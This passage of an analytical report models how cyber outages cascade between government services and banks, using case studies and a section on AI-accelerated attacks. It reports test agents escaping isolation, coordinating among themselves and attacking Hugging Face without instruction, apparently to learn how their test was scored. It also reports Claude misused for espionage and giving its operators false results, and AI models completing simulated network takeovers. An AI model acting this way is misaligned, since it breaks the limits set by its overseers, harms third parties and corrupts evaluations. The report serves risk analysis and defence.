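| Finance | Government bonds as collateral | Short-term borrowing |
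| Finance | Deposit guarantees | Depositors' willingness to wait |
| Government | Tax payments through banks | The treasury's income |
| Government | Bank transfers | Wages, pensions and benefits |
| Government | Bond markets | New borrowing |

Identity checks, registers and tax records mostly matter for new business. A bank that loses contact with the land register for a week can't grant new mortgages, but its existing borrowers keep paying. Settlement at the central bank is far more urgent because banks need it all day, as the TARGET outage showed. Access to government bonds is also urgent because banks borrow against them at short notice, and lenders have to be able to check that the bonds are there. If a treasury missed an interest payment because its computers were down, lenders might also become wary of government bonds, which nearly every bank holds.

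Deposit guarantees would probably help less in a cyber shock than in an ordinary crisis. They cover customers of a failed bank, and a bank with frozen computers may not have failed. The guarantee scheme also needs a list of depositors and balances, which normally comes from the bank's records, and if those records are corrupted, the scheme's administrators cannot determine whom to pay.

How urgently staff must repair a government system depends on when it fails. They have almost a month to fix a monthly payroll system that breaks the day after payday, but only a day if it breaks the day before.

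Government agencies and banks can often compensate for each other's outages, but not if both are down at once. They may rent computers from the same cloud company, and the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 disrupted both in Britain.

### A model with buffers

A simple way to add time is to give each service a buffer, meaning the time it can run on stored data or manual work after a needed input stops. The service then fails at:

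Failure time = time the input stopped + buffer

If the input returns before then, the service carries on. A service that needs several inputs fails at the earliest of their failure times.

Suppose a state data centre stops, and four services depend on it in a chain. The identity register can run on a standby copy for 2 hours. The benefit office can check claimants' papers by hand for 12 hours before the queue overwhelms it. The treasury can work from the office's last payment list for 24 hours, and the bank that pays out the benefits can advance its own money for 48 hours.

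| Service | Input it needs | Buffer (hours) | Fails at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity register | Data centre | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit office | Identity register | 12 | 14 |
| Treasury payments | Benefit office's list | 24 | 38 |
| Paying bank | Treasury's money | 48 | 86 |

If engineers restore the data centre at hour 30 and everything restarts at once, the cascade stops at the benefit office. The treasury can operate for 24 hours without a new list and has gone only 16, so the bank is not affected.

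But restarting usually takes time. If the register and the benefit office each need 6 hours to restart, the new list arrives at hour 42, which is 4 hours too late for the treasury. Engineers would have to restore the data centre by hour 26 for the list to arrive on time.

They could also replace a single input without restoring the data centre. If the benefit office starts accepting passports at hour 20 and reopens by hour 26, the treasury and the bank keep running even if the data centre stays offline for months.

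A percolation model sets every buffer to zero, so all four services would fail at hour 0, before any repair was possible. The two models give the same final result only if the outage lasts longer than 86 hours and nobody finds a substitute. Percolation shows where a cascade would end if people did nothing, and the buffer model adds the timing needed to estimate how much of it happens before they act.

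Buffers also make the branching ratio depend on how long the outage lasts. If five services rely on a register and have buffers of 1, 6, 24, 100 and 400 hours, one service fails in a three-hour outage, three fail in a two-day outage, and all five fail in a three-week outage.

Real buffers are harder to estimate than these. Manual work usually handles only part of the normal load, and several services may rely on the same fallback. For example, a call centre that can check identities for one bank may not have the capacity to do so for twenty.

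### What economists have modelled

Little quantitative work examines the links between public services and finance. The US government's 2019 list of 55 "national critical functions" includes functions from both, such as operating government, managing identities, and payment, clearing and settlement. Forecasting a cascade from it would also require knowing which functions each one depends on, and how long it can keep running if those fail. The New York Fed index by Baker and Lee covers financial institutions and their suppliers but not public services. A Carnegie Endowment report found that tools for measuring the sources of systemic cyber risk "remain very limited".

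The closest models use input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) uses this approach to model losses that spread across interdependent systems. *An Input-Output Model to Determine the Operability and Economic Impacts of IT* (Hyatt and Santos) uses it to model computer failures that affect other industries.

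One common version calculates "inoperability", the share of its normal output that a sector can't produce:

Inoperability = direct loss + sum of (dependence on another sector × that sector's inoperability)

Suppose an attack directly cuts government output by 20%, finance's dependence on government is 0.05, and government's dependence on finance is 0.3. Finance then loses 1% of its output, which lowers government output by another 0.3%, which lowers finance's output slightly more. The losses settle at about 20.3% for government and 1.0% for finance.

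The basic version does not account for time, but a dynamic version lets each sector recover at its own speed, so longer outages cause larger losses. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a project that used the dynamic version to compare extreme scenarios on a common basis. The project first estimated the damage to the sectors an attack hits, then the ripple effects.

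Input-output models are useful for adding up losses across an economy, but they represent links between government and finance poorly. They spread losses in proportion, so even a brief outage at a register reduces banks' output in the model, though in practice a bank may not notice for a day. They also measure dependence by spending. If a bank pays a few dollars for a land register check that it must make before lending $300,000, the table records only the few dollars.

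### Costa Rica collects taxes on paper

By 18 April 2022, the ransomware group Conti had locked the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry. Two days later, the tax and customs platforms were closed to outside users, and payroll services for the education ministry and the electoral court were down, according to Reuters' *Cyberattack hits Costa Rica ministry, government has to disable services* (2022). Income taxes and customs duties had brought in just over half of the government's revenue in 2021.

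Customs had little to fall back on while its system was down. Q Costa Rica reported that the ministry brought in a manual procedure, which the exporters' chamber said was cumbersome and dated from 2008. Officials gave exports priority, so non-perishable imports sat in port for 20 to 25 days. The customs system reopened on 24 June, about two months after the attack, according to EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022).

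Tax collection had a better fallback. The ministry told taxpayers to pay through their local banks. *The country is under attack!*, a blog post on the website of CIAT, an international body of tax administrations, describes how officials revived an old paper form for the 1,000 biggest taxpayers. In its account, officials contacted these taxpayers one by one over a weekend and taught them to fill in the form, which younger bank cashiers had never seen. The officials took the payments first and left the checking for later. A new online payment portal opened on 13 June.

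The rating agency Moody's (2022), in *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks*, kept its forecast of a budget deficit of about 4.8% of GDP but warned that the deficit could be larger. By its figures, income taxes and customs duties brought in 8.3% of GDP a year. Without the paper forms, the government could have lost about 1.4% of GDP over two months, assuming the revenue came in evenly. The government had some spare cash and access to a $284 million IMF payment, and it reportedly kept selling bonds domestically.

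Wages were more of a problem. The government promised to pay salaries, pensions and debts on time, but the attack affected the pay of at least 12,000 of the education ministry's 88,000 employees. The Tico Times' *Conti Group hacking affects Costa Rican teachers* explains that staff could not enter new teachers, extra lessons or additional payments into the payroll system. This suggests that old payroll data worked well enough only for people whose pay hadn't changed.

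The attack did a lot of harm to trade and some to public employees, but there is no sign that it spread to the banks, which served as the fallback. An attack that also stopped the banks would have cut off the paper forms, the wages and the bond sales together, so this incident provides little evidence about a shock that hits both government systems and banks.

### Ukraine's property market waits a month

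On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack took down the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 state databases. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* reports that hackers from Russian military intelligence were probably responsible. The ministry restored the registers in stages:

| Back in service | Registers | Days after the attack |
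|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Powers of attorney, inheritance, notarial forms | 11 |
| 4 January | Births, marriages and other civil events | 16 |
| 9 January | Companies and other organisations | 21 |
| 20 January | Property and the remaining registers | 32 |

These dates come from Kryzhnyi (2024), *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*, and from later reports by Ukrinform (2025), *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*, and Interfax-Ukraine (2025), *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack*.

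Notaries kept doing some of their work during the outage. When their registers returned, the Justice Ministry said it would record everything from the downtime within five business days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. But without the property register, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate, and most deals went on hold, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note to its clients, *Ukraine* (2025).

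The difference seems to be whether people can correct a mistake afterwards. If a company in Costa Rica paid the wrong tax on a paper form, officials could send it another bill. If a Ukrainian notary had recorded a house sale on paper, nobody could have been sure that the seller hadn't already sold the house or pledged it to a bank. A register exists mainly to prevent that uncertainty, so manual work is a poor substitute for one.

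The effect on Ukraine's banks is unclear. The attack probably delayed new loans secured on property. It may also have made bad loans harder to collect, since the restored systems listed by Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, include the registers for claims on movable property, debt enforcement and bankruptcy. A bank can usually survive a month without new mortgages, but a family due to move house on 20 December had almost no buffer against the delay.

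Justice Minister Olha Stefanishyna said that the ministry had preserved all the data in the registers. If the attackers had secretly altered the ownership records, banks might have doubted the collateral behind existing loans.

### Brazil disconnects a provider

In Brazil, C&M Software connected about 20 smaller institutions to the central bank's payment systems. In mid-2025, criminals used this connection to steal money from institutions' accounts at the central bank.

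Criminals stole money from Brazilian financial institutions without needing a flaw in the central bank's own system. São Paulo's police traced the theft to the account of an employee whom the criminals had approached. According to LACNIC's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025), the thieves then moved the money in hundreds of transfers over Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. C&M said the attack involved fraudulent use of its clients' credentials, so the payments may well have looked genuine. BMP, one of those clients, told reporters that intruders had entered its account and those of five other institutions (Insurance Journal, 2025).

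BMP reported a loss of $97 million to the police, and two other institutions reportedly declared losses of $19 million and $9 million. Estimates of the total vary. bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* reports that the money belonged to the institutions, not their customers, and that BMP said it had enough collateral to cover its loss. BMP in effect absorbed the loss with its own resources, and the losses do not appear to have brought down any other bank.

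In response, the central bank ordered C&M to cut off institutions' access. Accounts differ on the date of the order and how many institutions it covered. LACNIC says the central bank temporarily disconnected C&M itself, which would have cut off clients that had lost nothing. Cutting off access was probably the right decision, because a stolen instant payment can be hard to recover. But it also caused an outage in instant payments, which customers notice within minutes.

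Two months later, on 29 August, hackers attempted a theft of similar size, trying to make more than $130 million in unauthorised transfers through another provider, Sinqia (ThaiCERT, *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix*, 2025). This time the provider halted its Pix processing when it noticed the problem.

Of the links between finance and the state, access to the central bank is the one that lets an attacker steal directly and gives defenders the least time to respond. In Ukraine, officials could spend weeks deciding how to restore a register safely. In Brazil, the institutions could have lost more money with each hour of delay, but disconnecting them interrupted service to their customers.

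### The fire in Daejeon

The best-documented case is an accidental fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. At about 8:15 p.m. on Friday 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving it out of a server room. According to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, an official plan for rebuilding the government's systems by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026), power to the burning room went off at 11:02 p.m., and every other system in the building shut down between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. The shutdown stopped all 709 systems, although the fire destroyed only 96 of them.

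Finance felt the failure through three links, which the country's financial regulator listed on the Sunday, as Financial News (2025), in *Financial Sector Holds Second Emergency Response Meeting*, reported:

- Banks could not verify the national identity card, which customers use to open accounts.
- Banks could not automatically fetch the official records they use to check a borrower's income.
- The post office, which also offers banking, had trouble with transfers.

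Most of the disruption was brief. Kbank and Toss Bank, which have no branches, temporarily stopped taking applications for several kinds of loan, while KakaoBank asked applicants for scanned documents. On Monday morning, tellers at other banks were checking identity cards by calling an automated government phone line. The Korea Times' *Gov't data disruptions hit Korea's financial services ahead of Chuseok holiday* (2025) reports delays but no major breakdown for consumers. By that afternoon, the loan records and post office transfers were working again, and only the identity card check was still down. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities* (2025) reports that banks accepted driving licences, passports and mobile IDs that people already had.

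By noon that Monday, the government had restored only 62 of its systems, less than a tenth. The financial sector recovered much sooner because it needed only a few of those systems and had substitutes for the most important one. Counting failed systems would have greatly overstated the effect on banks.

The treasury also did well. The finance ministry said on 28 September that its main system was working again, two days before it had to receive and transfer large sums at the end of the month. It also had its own passwords and one-time codes ready in case the government's shared login service stayed down, according to Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Government IT System Recovery Speed*. The post office's banking service was partly lucky, because its servers were on the second floor, while the mail servers were on the fifth, where the fire was.

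Other services were down far longer, and full recovery took 95 days. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems in the government's initial count had a standby server elsewhere, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. State auditors later found that the centre had set no target recovery times and had started recovery with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Financial News's *BAI* (2026) reports that 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return.

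The buffer model shows why the order of repairs matters. Suppose systems A and B each take 10 hours to restore and must be repaired one at a time. Services that rely on A can wait 12 hours, while those that rely on B can wait 100. Both systems return in time if A is repaired first, but repairing B first delays A until hour 20, eight hours too late.

Most of the cost of the fire fell outside the data centre. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the centre estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, while auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including the cost to society.

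The committee's plan sets recovery targets by importance. Critical systems such as the resident register must return within an hour, essential public services within 3 to 12 hours, and important administrative systems within one to five days. South Korean rules already give financial firms 3 hours to restore core work and insurers 24 hours. These limits could clash if a bank's core work relied on a public service that was down for 12 hours, because the bank would have to run without that service for at least 9 hours to keep its own outage within 3 hours. One of the plan's advisers objected that the interior ministry's limits of 12 hours and five days were too generous for cloud systems, but impossible for older ones if the state first had to buy new servers.

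The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. It wants to keep classified data in public data centres and move the rest to private clouds, with copies in different places. That should make a single fire much less damaging. But it could make more public services depend on the same cloud suppliers as banks, and an outage at one of them could stop a bank and the agency it relies on at the same time.

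## How AI changes the speed and number of attacks

AI enters a cascade model through the numbers that describe the attack. Four of them matter most:

| Quantity | What it determines in the model |
|---|---|
| Entry points attacked at the same time | How many organisations fail at the start |
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | How many organisations still lack the repair when attacks begin |
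| Time a compromise takes to spread | The branching ratio |
| Time to contain and repair | The branching ratio, and how many buffers run out |

There is good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to attack many organisations at once. The evidence on exploitation and spread is weaker, and hardly anyone has measured how AI affects repair.

### From 20 hours of work to $50 of computing

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed all 32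 in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody defended it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a setup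 error gave the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

These results help in estimating the cost of attacks, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that an attack on a real bank succeeds. Ten experts would need about a year to break into 1,000 networks like The Last Ones, at 20 hours each. Even if a typical AI run costs ten times as much as the fastest one on Zero Energy, 1,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and they could all take place on the same day. The supply of skilled people used to limit the number of simultaneous attacks, but the limit is increasingly money and access to a capable model.

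Capable models are also becoming freely available sooner. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap persists, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download by mid-2027.

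### Attacks since late 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions in each operation. Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also gave its operators some false results, such as login details that didn't work.

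In February 2026 the security firm Gambit Security reported that an unidentified attacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including tax and voter records. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach.

Official warnings have multiplied since then. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC attributes much of the rise to ready-made attack software that runs on cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law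 enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has dealt with "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is about eight times the spring daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes breaches that don't, and a break-in at one shared supplier can produce many reports.

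The American warnings are harder to quantify. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. It lists recent incidents at the Treasury, other departments and large financial firms, but it isn't clear which involved AI. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI named no victims, and officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread outages in the United States that autumn. AI-assisted attacks have clearly become more common, but a modeller could not take a growth rate from these sources.

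The spread of the tools is easier to see. Developers released one in July 2026 for companies to test their own defences, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 installations visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these installations, so the total is not a count of attackers. It suggests, however, that withdrawing a tool does little to stop its spread once people have copies.

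### Coordination without a human attacker

Running many attacks at once used to take organisation as well as skill, because someone had to divide up the work and pass on what each person learned. In July 2026, AI agents divided up the work and passed on what they learned among themselves.

OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another made contact. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no person had told them to. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

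More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and the group exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. One agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

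If 700 agents share what they learn, one agent's success in breaking into a system can help all the others, so more organisations could fail at the same time than if each agent had to find its own way in. Nagaraj and Lee found that agents with nothing else in common can produce a common shock by copying one another. The agents in this incident did influence one another, but the incident does not test the model.

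The conditions were unusual because the agents had similar tasks and shared some of OpenAI's internal systems, and most of those involved in the attack focused on one company. METR also had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI, and it describes that AI as often unreliable. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without a human attacker, but it does not show that they could do so against hundreds of banks.

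### Exploitation against repair

Once a flaw becomes public, attackers race to exploit it while organisations install the repair, or patch. Suppose 1,000 institutions run the same flawed program. Every institution that hasn't yet installed the patch has the same chance of doing so each day, and the mean time is 20 days. The share still unpatched is then:

Share unpatched after t days = exp(−t / 20)

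An attacker who needs 30 days to exploit the flaw finds 22% of the group, or 223 institutions, still exposed, while one who needs a day finds 95%, or 951.

The attacker also has to reach each institution before it installs the patch. If an unpatched institution lasts an average of *a* days once attacks begin, then:

Share hit = share unpatched when attacks begin × 20 / (20 + a)

| Average time an unpatched institution lasts (a) | Share hit if attacks begin after 30 days | Share hit if attacks begin after 1 day | Average wait before a break-in |
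|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 4% | 16% | 17 days |
| 10 days | 15% | 63% | 7 days |
| 1 day | 21% | 91% | 1 day |

The last column measures time from the start of the attacks and covers only the institutions that are hit. In the slowest case, attackers break into about 37 of the 1,000 institutions over weeks, and each break-in looks like a separate incident. In the fastest case, they break into about 906, most of them within two days, which amounts to a common shock.

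Patching faster helps only if it keeps pace with exploitation. Cutting the mean patch time from 20 days to 5 would leave fewer than 3 of the 1,000 institutions exposed after 30 days, but 819 would still be exposed after one day. Reducing the exposed share to 22% within a day would require a mean patch time of 16 hours.

The 20-day figure is illustrative. Real patching is more uneven than the formula implies, since a bank may fix an urgent flaw in two days and leave an old system unpatched for years. This unevenness would make the early exposure smaller than 95% and leave more systems exposed in the long run.

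The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation seems to be falling. Adrian and colleagues reproduce data from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks this gap. The average gap has shrunk markedly since 2018, and the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has risen sharply. In those cases, even very fast patching comes too late to prevent the first attacks.

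The data cover only flaws that someone exploited, not the many that attackers ignored. They may also exaggerate the recent fall if flaws are grouped by year of disclosure, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 cannot yet have a gap of three years.

AI had not produced a wave of attacks on newly disclosed flaws by the autumn of 2026. Microsoft and other companies were issuing more patches, but *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had seen widespread exploitation of the flaws they fixed. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Later that month, the NCSC said attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses.

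The recent rise therefore seems to come mostly from weaknesses that organisations had left in place, such as a forgotten login key. These were always exploitable, but finding them took more time than most attackers were willing to spend. Faster searching lets attackers find many of them in the same few weeks. This isn't quite a common shock, because each organisation's mistakes may be its own, but a model that treats them as independent will underestimate how many organisations fail together.

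More discoveries also mean more patches to install. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand flaws in one month of 2026. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC's technology chief told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. If a bank's staff can test and install 40 patches a week and 60 arrive, the backlog will reach 200 after ten weeks. A new patch would then wait five weeks unless staff prioritised it. Faster discovery can therefore delay repairs, even if every patch is ready the day its flaw becomes public.

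### Spread against containment

Attackers who have broken into one computer usually try to reach others, and defenders try to isolate each compromised machine before that happens. If compromises spread at a steady pace, the branching ratio is:

Branching ratio = average time to contain / average time to spread

Adrian and colleagues cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they broke into to another, an interval called "breakout time". They describe this as a 65% reduction over the year, which would put the 2024 average at 83 minutes, but CrowdStrike's report for 2024 gave 48 minutes. The 65% seems to be the increase in attackers' speed, which corresponds to a reduction in time of about 40%.

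| Average time to contain | Branching ratio at 48 minutes | Branching ratio at 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 minutes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 40 minutes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 2.5 | 4.1 |

In 2024, a team that needed 40 minutes to contain a compromised machine would have kept the ratio below 1, and one compromised machine would have led to about six in total, including itself, before the spread died out. The same team's ratio is now above 1. If containment times vary randomly around the average, the number of compromised machines doubles about every 73 minutes while there are others to reach. With a two-hour containment time, it doubles about every 27 minutes.

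CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI. It also reports a fall in breakout time, but AI cannot explain all of that fall, because attackers were already getting faster. CrowdStrike's figures come from the intrusions it observes, and it sells protection against such attacks.

The calculation also goes beyond the data, because breakout time measures only the attacker's first move. Later moves may be slower, and the attacker may be unable to reach any other machines from some of them. Most importantly, the figure describes spread within one organisation. An attacker needs some connection between two banks to get from one to the other, such as a supplier with access to both, and there is no comparable average for that step. The 29-minute figure helps show how quickly a single break-in could disable a whole bank, but it would be a mistake to use it in a model as the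 time between one bank's failure and the next.

At the average speeds, staff have little time to respond. In CrowdStrike's fastest cases, attackers moved to other machines within seconds and began copying data within minutes. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let their systems isolate affected machines and cancel stolen login details automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. If containment took one minute and attackers took 29 minutes to spread, the ratio of the two times would be about 0.03. But a false alarm could cause automatic isolation to disconnect a healthy system that other organisations rely on.

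### What defenders gain

The abilities that make AI useful to attackers also help defenders. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, in which large technology and financial companies use the model for defence and to make open-source software safer. Defenders who find a flaw first can start patching earlier. In the patching example, the share exposed falls from 100% to 61% if institutions begin patching 10 days before attackers can exploit the flaw, and to 22% if they begin 30 days before. But Adrian and colleagues warn that access to advanced defensive tools could stay concentrated in a few countries and institutions.

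AI can also shorten the time it takes to contain an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) also expects faster detection and response. But David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

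The NCSC also says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current tools are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may not be. This is the best evidence that AI-enabled attacks can be stopped, and it suggests that much of the recent rise came from attacks on organisations with poor security.

This may not hold for the newest models. The centre can report only on attacks that someone noticed, and criminals with cheap tools have good reason to start with the easiest targets. A week later, on the day the Zero Energy results appeared, the centre published a more urgently titled post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In that test, the simulated network had stronger security than earlier ones, but the models still got in every time. A real security team might have stopped them, but the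 institute hasn't yet shown whether one would.

### Steps that stay slow

AI speeds up only some parts of an attack. People still choose the targets and supervise current tools, according to ThreatRoundup. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have similar AI, the advantage will go to whoever has what AI can't replace, such as rare skills, access to physical systems or a willing insider. The theft from Brazilian institutions in 2025 depended partly on such an insider.

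Repair has more of these slow steps. AI may write a patch in minutes, but a bank still has to test it against its other systems, approve it and schedule a restart. Skipping the tests is risky, as the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed. Recovering lost or corrupted data can take far longer. Britain's National Risk Register for 2026 includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite data across financial infrastructure and restoring the systems takes years.

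The financial steps also follow their own schedule. The wholesale payment system closes at the same hour regardless of the attack's speed, and a bank with a noon deadline for delivering collateral still has until noon. An AI-enabled attack can therefore reach many banks in a day, while the resulting missed payments and forced sales take days or weeks.

Faster attacks can also delay recovery, because more victims need help at the same time. Suppose 100 banks need help from ten specialist teams, and each bank takes a team two days. If the break-ins are spread evenly over 200 days, a team is always free and every bank is running again after two days. If all 100 happen on the same day, the last ten banks have to wait for a free team and aren't running again until day 20. Some banks may not survive an outage that long, even if they could have survived one of two days.

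## Where the models fail when the attacker adapts

Economists and physicists designed most cascade models for accidents. The models usually assume that the first failures are random and happen only once, that the network and the rates of spread stay fixed, that defences don't change where failures occur, and that past incidents are representative of future ones. An adaptive attacker can violate all six assumptions by choosing targets and timing based on what it learns about the system and changing them as defenders respond.

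| Assumption | What an adaptive attacker can do | Can modellers repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The first failures are random | Pick the most damaging target, entry point and day | Yes, by calculating the worst case as well as the average |
| They happen once | Strike again during the recovery | Partly. Simulations can add later attacks, but there is little data on their timing |
| The network is fixed | Open new routes, and benefit when defenders disconnect systems | Partly. Models can redraw the links at each step, but not the links nobody knows about |
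| Rates of spread are constant | Speed up the spread, or wait until defenders are slow | Yes, by testing a range of rates |
| Failures don't depend on defences | Move to whatever defenders watch least | Partly, by modelling a game between the two sides, with guesses about the attacker's aims and costs |
| Past incidents are a fair sample | Avoid the most important systems until the attack that matters | Not with incident data alone. Scenarios can fill the gap but don't supply a probability |

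### Random and targeted removal

In the coupled-network model of Buldyrev and his co-authors, nodes fail at random. An attacker with a map of the networks could remove the best-connected nodes first. *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (2010) extends the model to such attacks by converting each into an equivalent random attack on a different pair of networks.

The percolation equations give the thresholds below for random networks with an average of four links per node. The attacker ranks the nodes by their initial number of links and removes them in that order, starting with the most connected. In the coupled case, it removes nodes from only one of the two networks.

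| | Share removed before collapse, at random | Share removed before collapse, best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 75% | 36% |
| Two fully dependent networks | 39% | 21% |

Targeting roughly halves the number of removals needed in both cases. It also makes the coupled pair collapse with less warning, because about 43% of the nodes still work just before the collapse, compared with 31% under random removal.

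Protecting the hubs is a good defence for a single network with a few very large hubs, because the network can then lose almost all its other nodes and stay connected. The 2010 paper found that coupled networks of this kind remain much more vulnerable even when the hubs are protected, because a protected hub still fails if its partner in the other network does.

An attacker may also choose targets by whether they depend on another network instead of by how many links they have. *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (2019) tested this on pairs of random networks with a million nodes each. When 90% of the nodes depended on the other network, the pair collapsed sooner if the attacker removed the dependent nodes first. *Percolation of partially interdependent networks under targeted attack* (2011) works out when attacking both networks at once causes a sudden collapse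 rather than a gradual one.

### Algorithms that look for critical nodes

Removing the best-connected nodes first isn't always most damaging, because a node with only two links may be the sole bridge between two large clusters. No fast method is known for finding the smallest set of nodes that breaks up a large network, so researchers use approximations. By 2019, some used machine learning. *A Quick Framework for Evaluating Worst Robustness of Complex Networks* (2024) cites two early examples, FINDER from 2020 and a 2021 method that also looks for early-warning signs of collapse.

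FINDER learns by trial and error which removals will do the most damage over the whole attack, not just at the next step. Its developers trained it on artificial networks of only 30 to 50 nodes, according to *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025), a study of interventions against criminal networks. *Encoding Node Diffusion Competence and Role Significance for Network Dismantling* (2023) describes two successors that choose all their targets in one pass. The survey *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025) lists many more, including one for networks whose links are uncertain.

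These methods were all designed for single networks. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm trained on more than 20,000 small artificial pairs of networks and tested on nine real ones, from air travel to social media. On the paper's main measures, it did about 7% to 10% better than the next best method.

That gain is modest, and learned methods are not always better than conventional ones. *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling* (2019) reports that a conventional method broke up a crime network by removing 161 nodes, while an early learned method had to remove 185. Gu and colleagues found that their algorithm did significantly worse when they trained it on a less realistic kind of artificial network.

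The advantage of targeting varies much more between networks than between algorithms. In one test, Gu and colleagues alternately protected 1% of the nodes and removed another 1%. In the air travel network, targeted removal left average connectivity 68% lower than random removal did. In a food trade network, it was only 15% lower.

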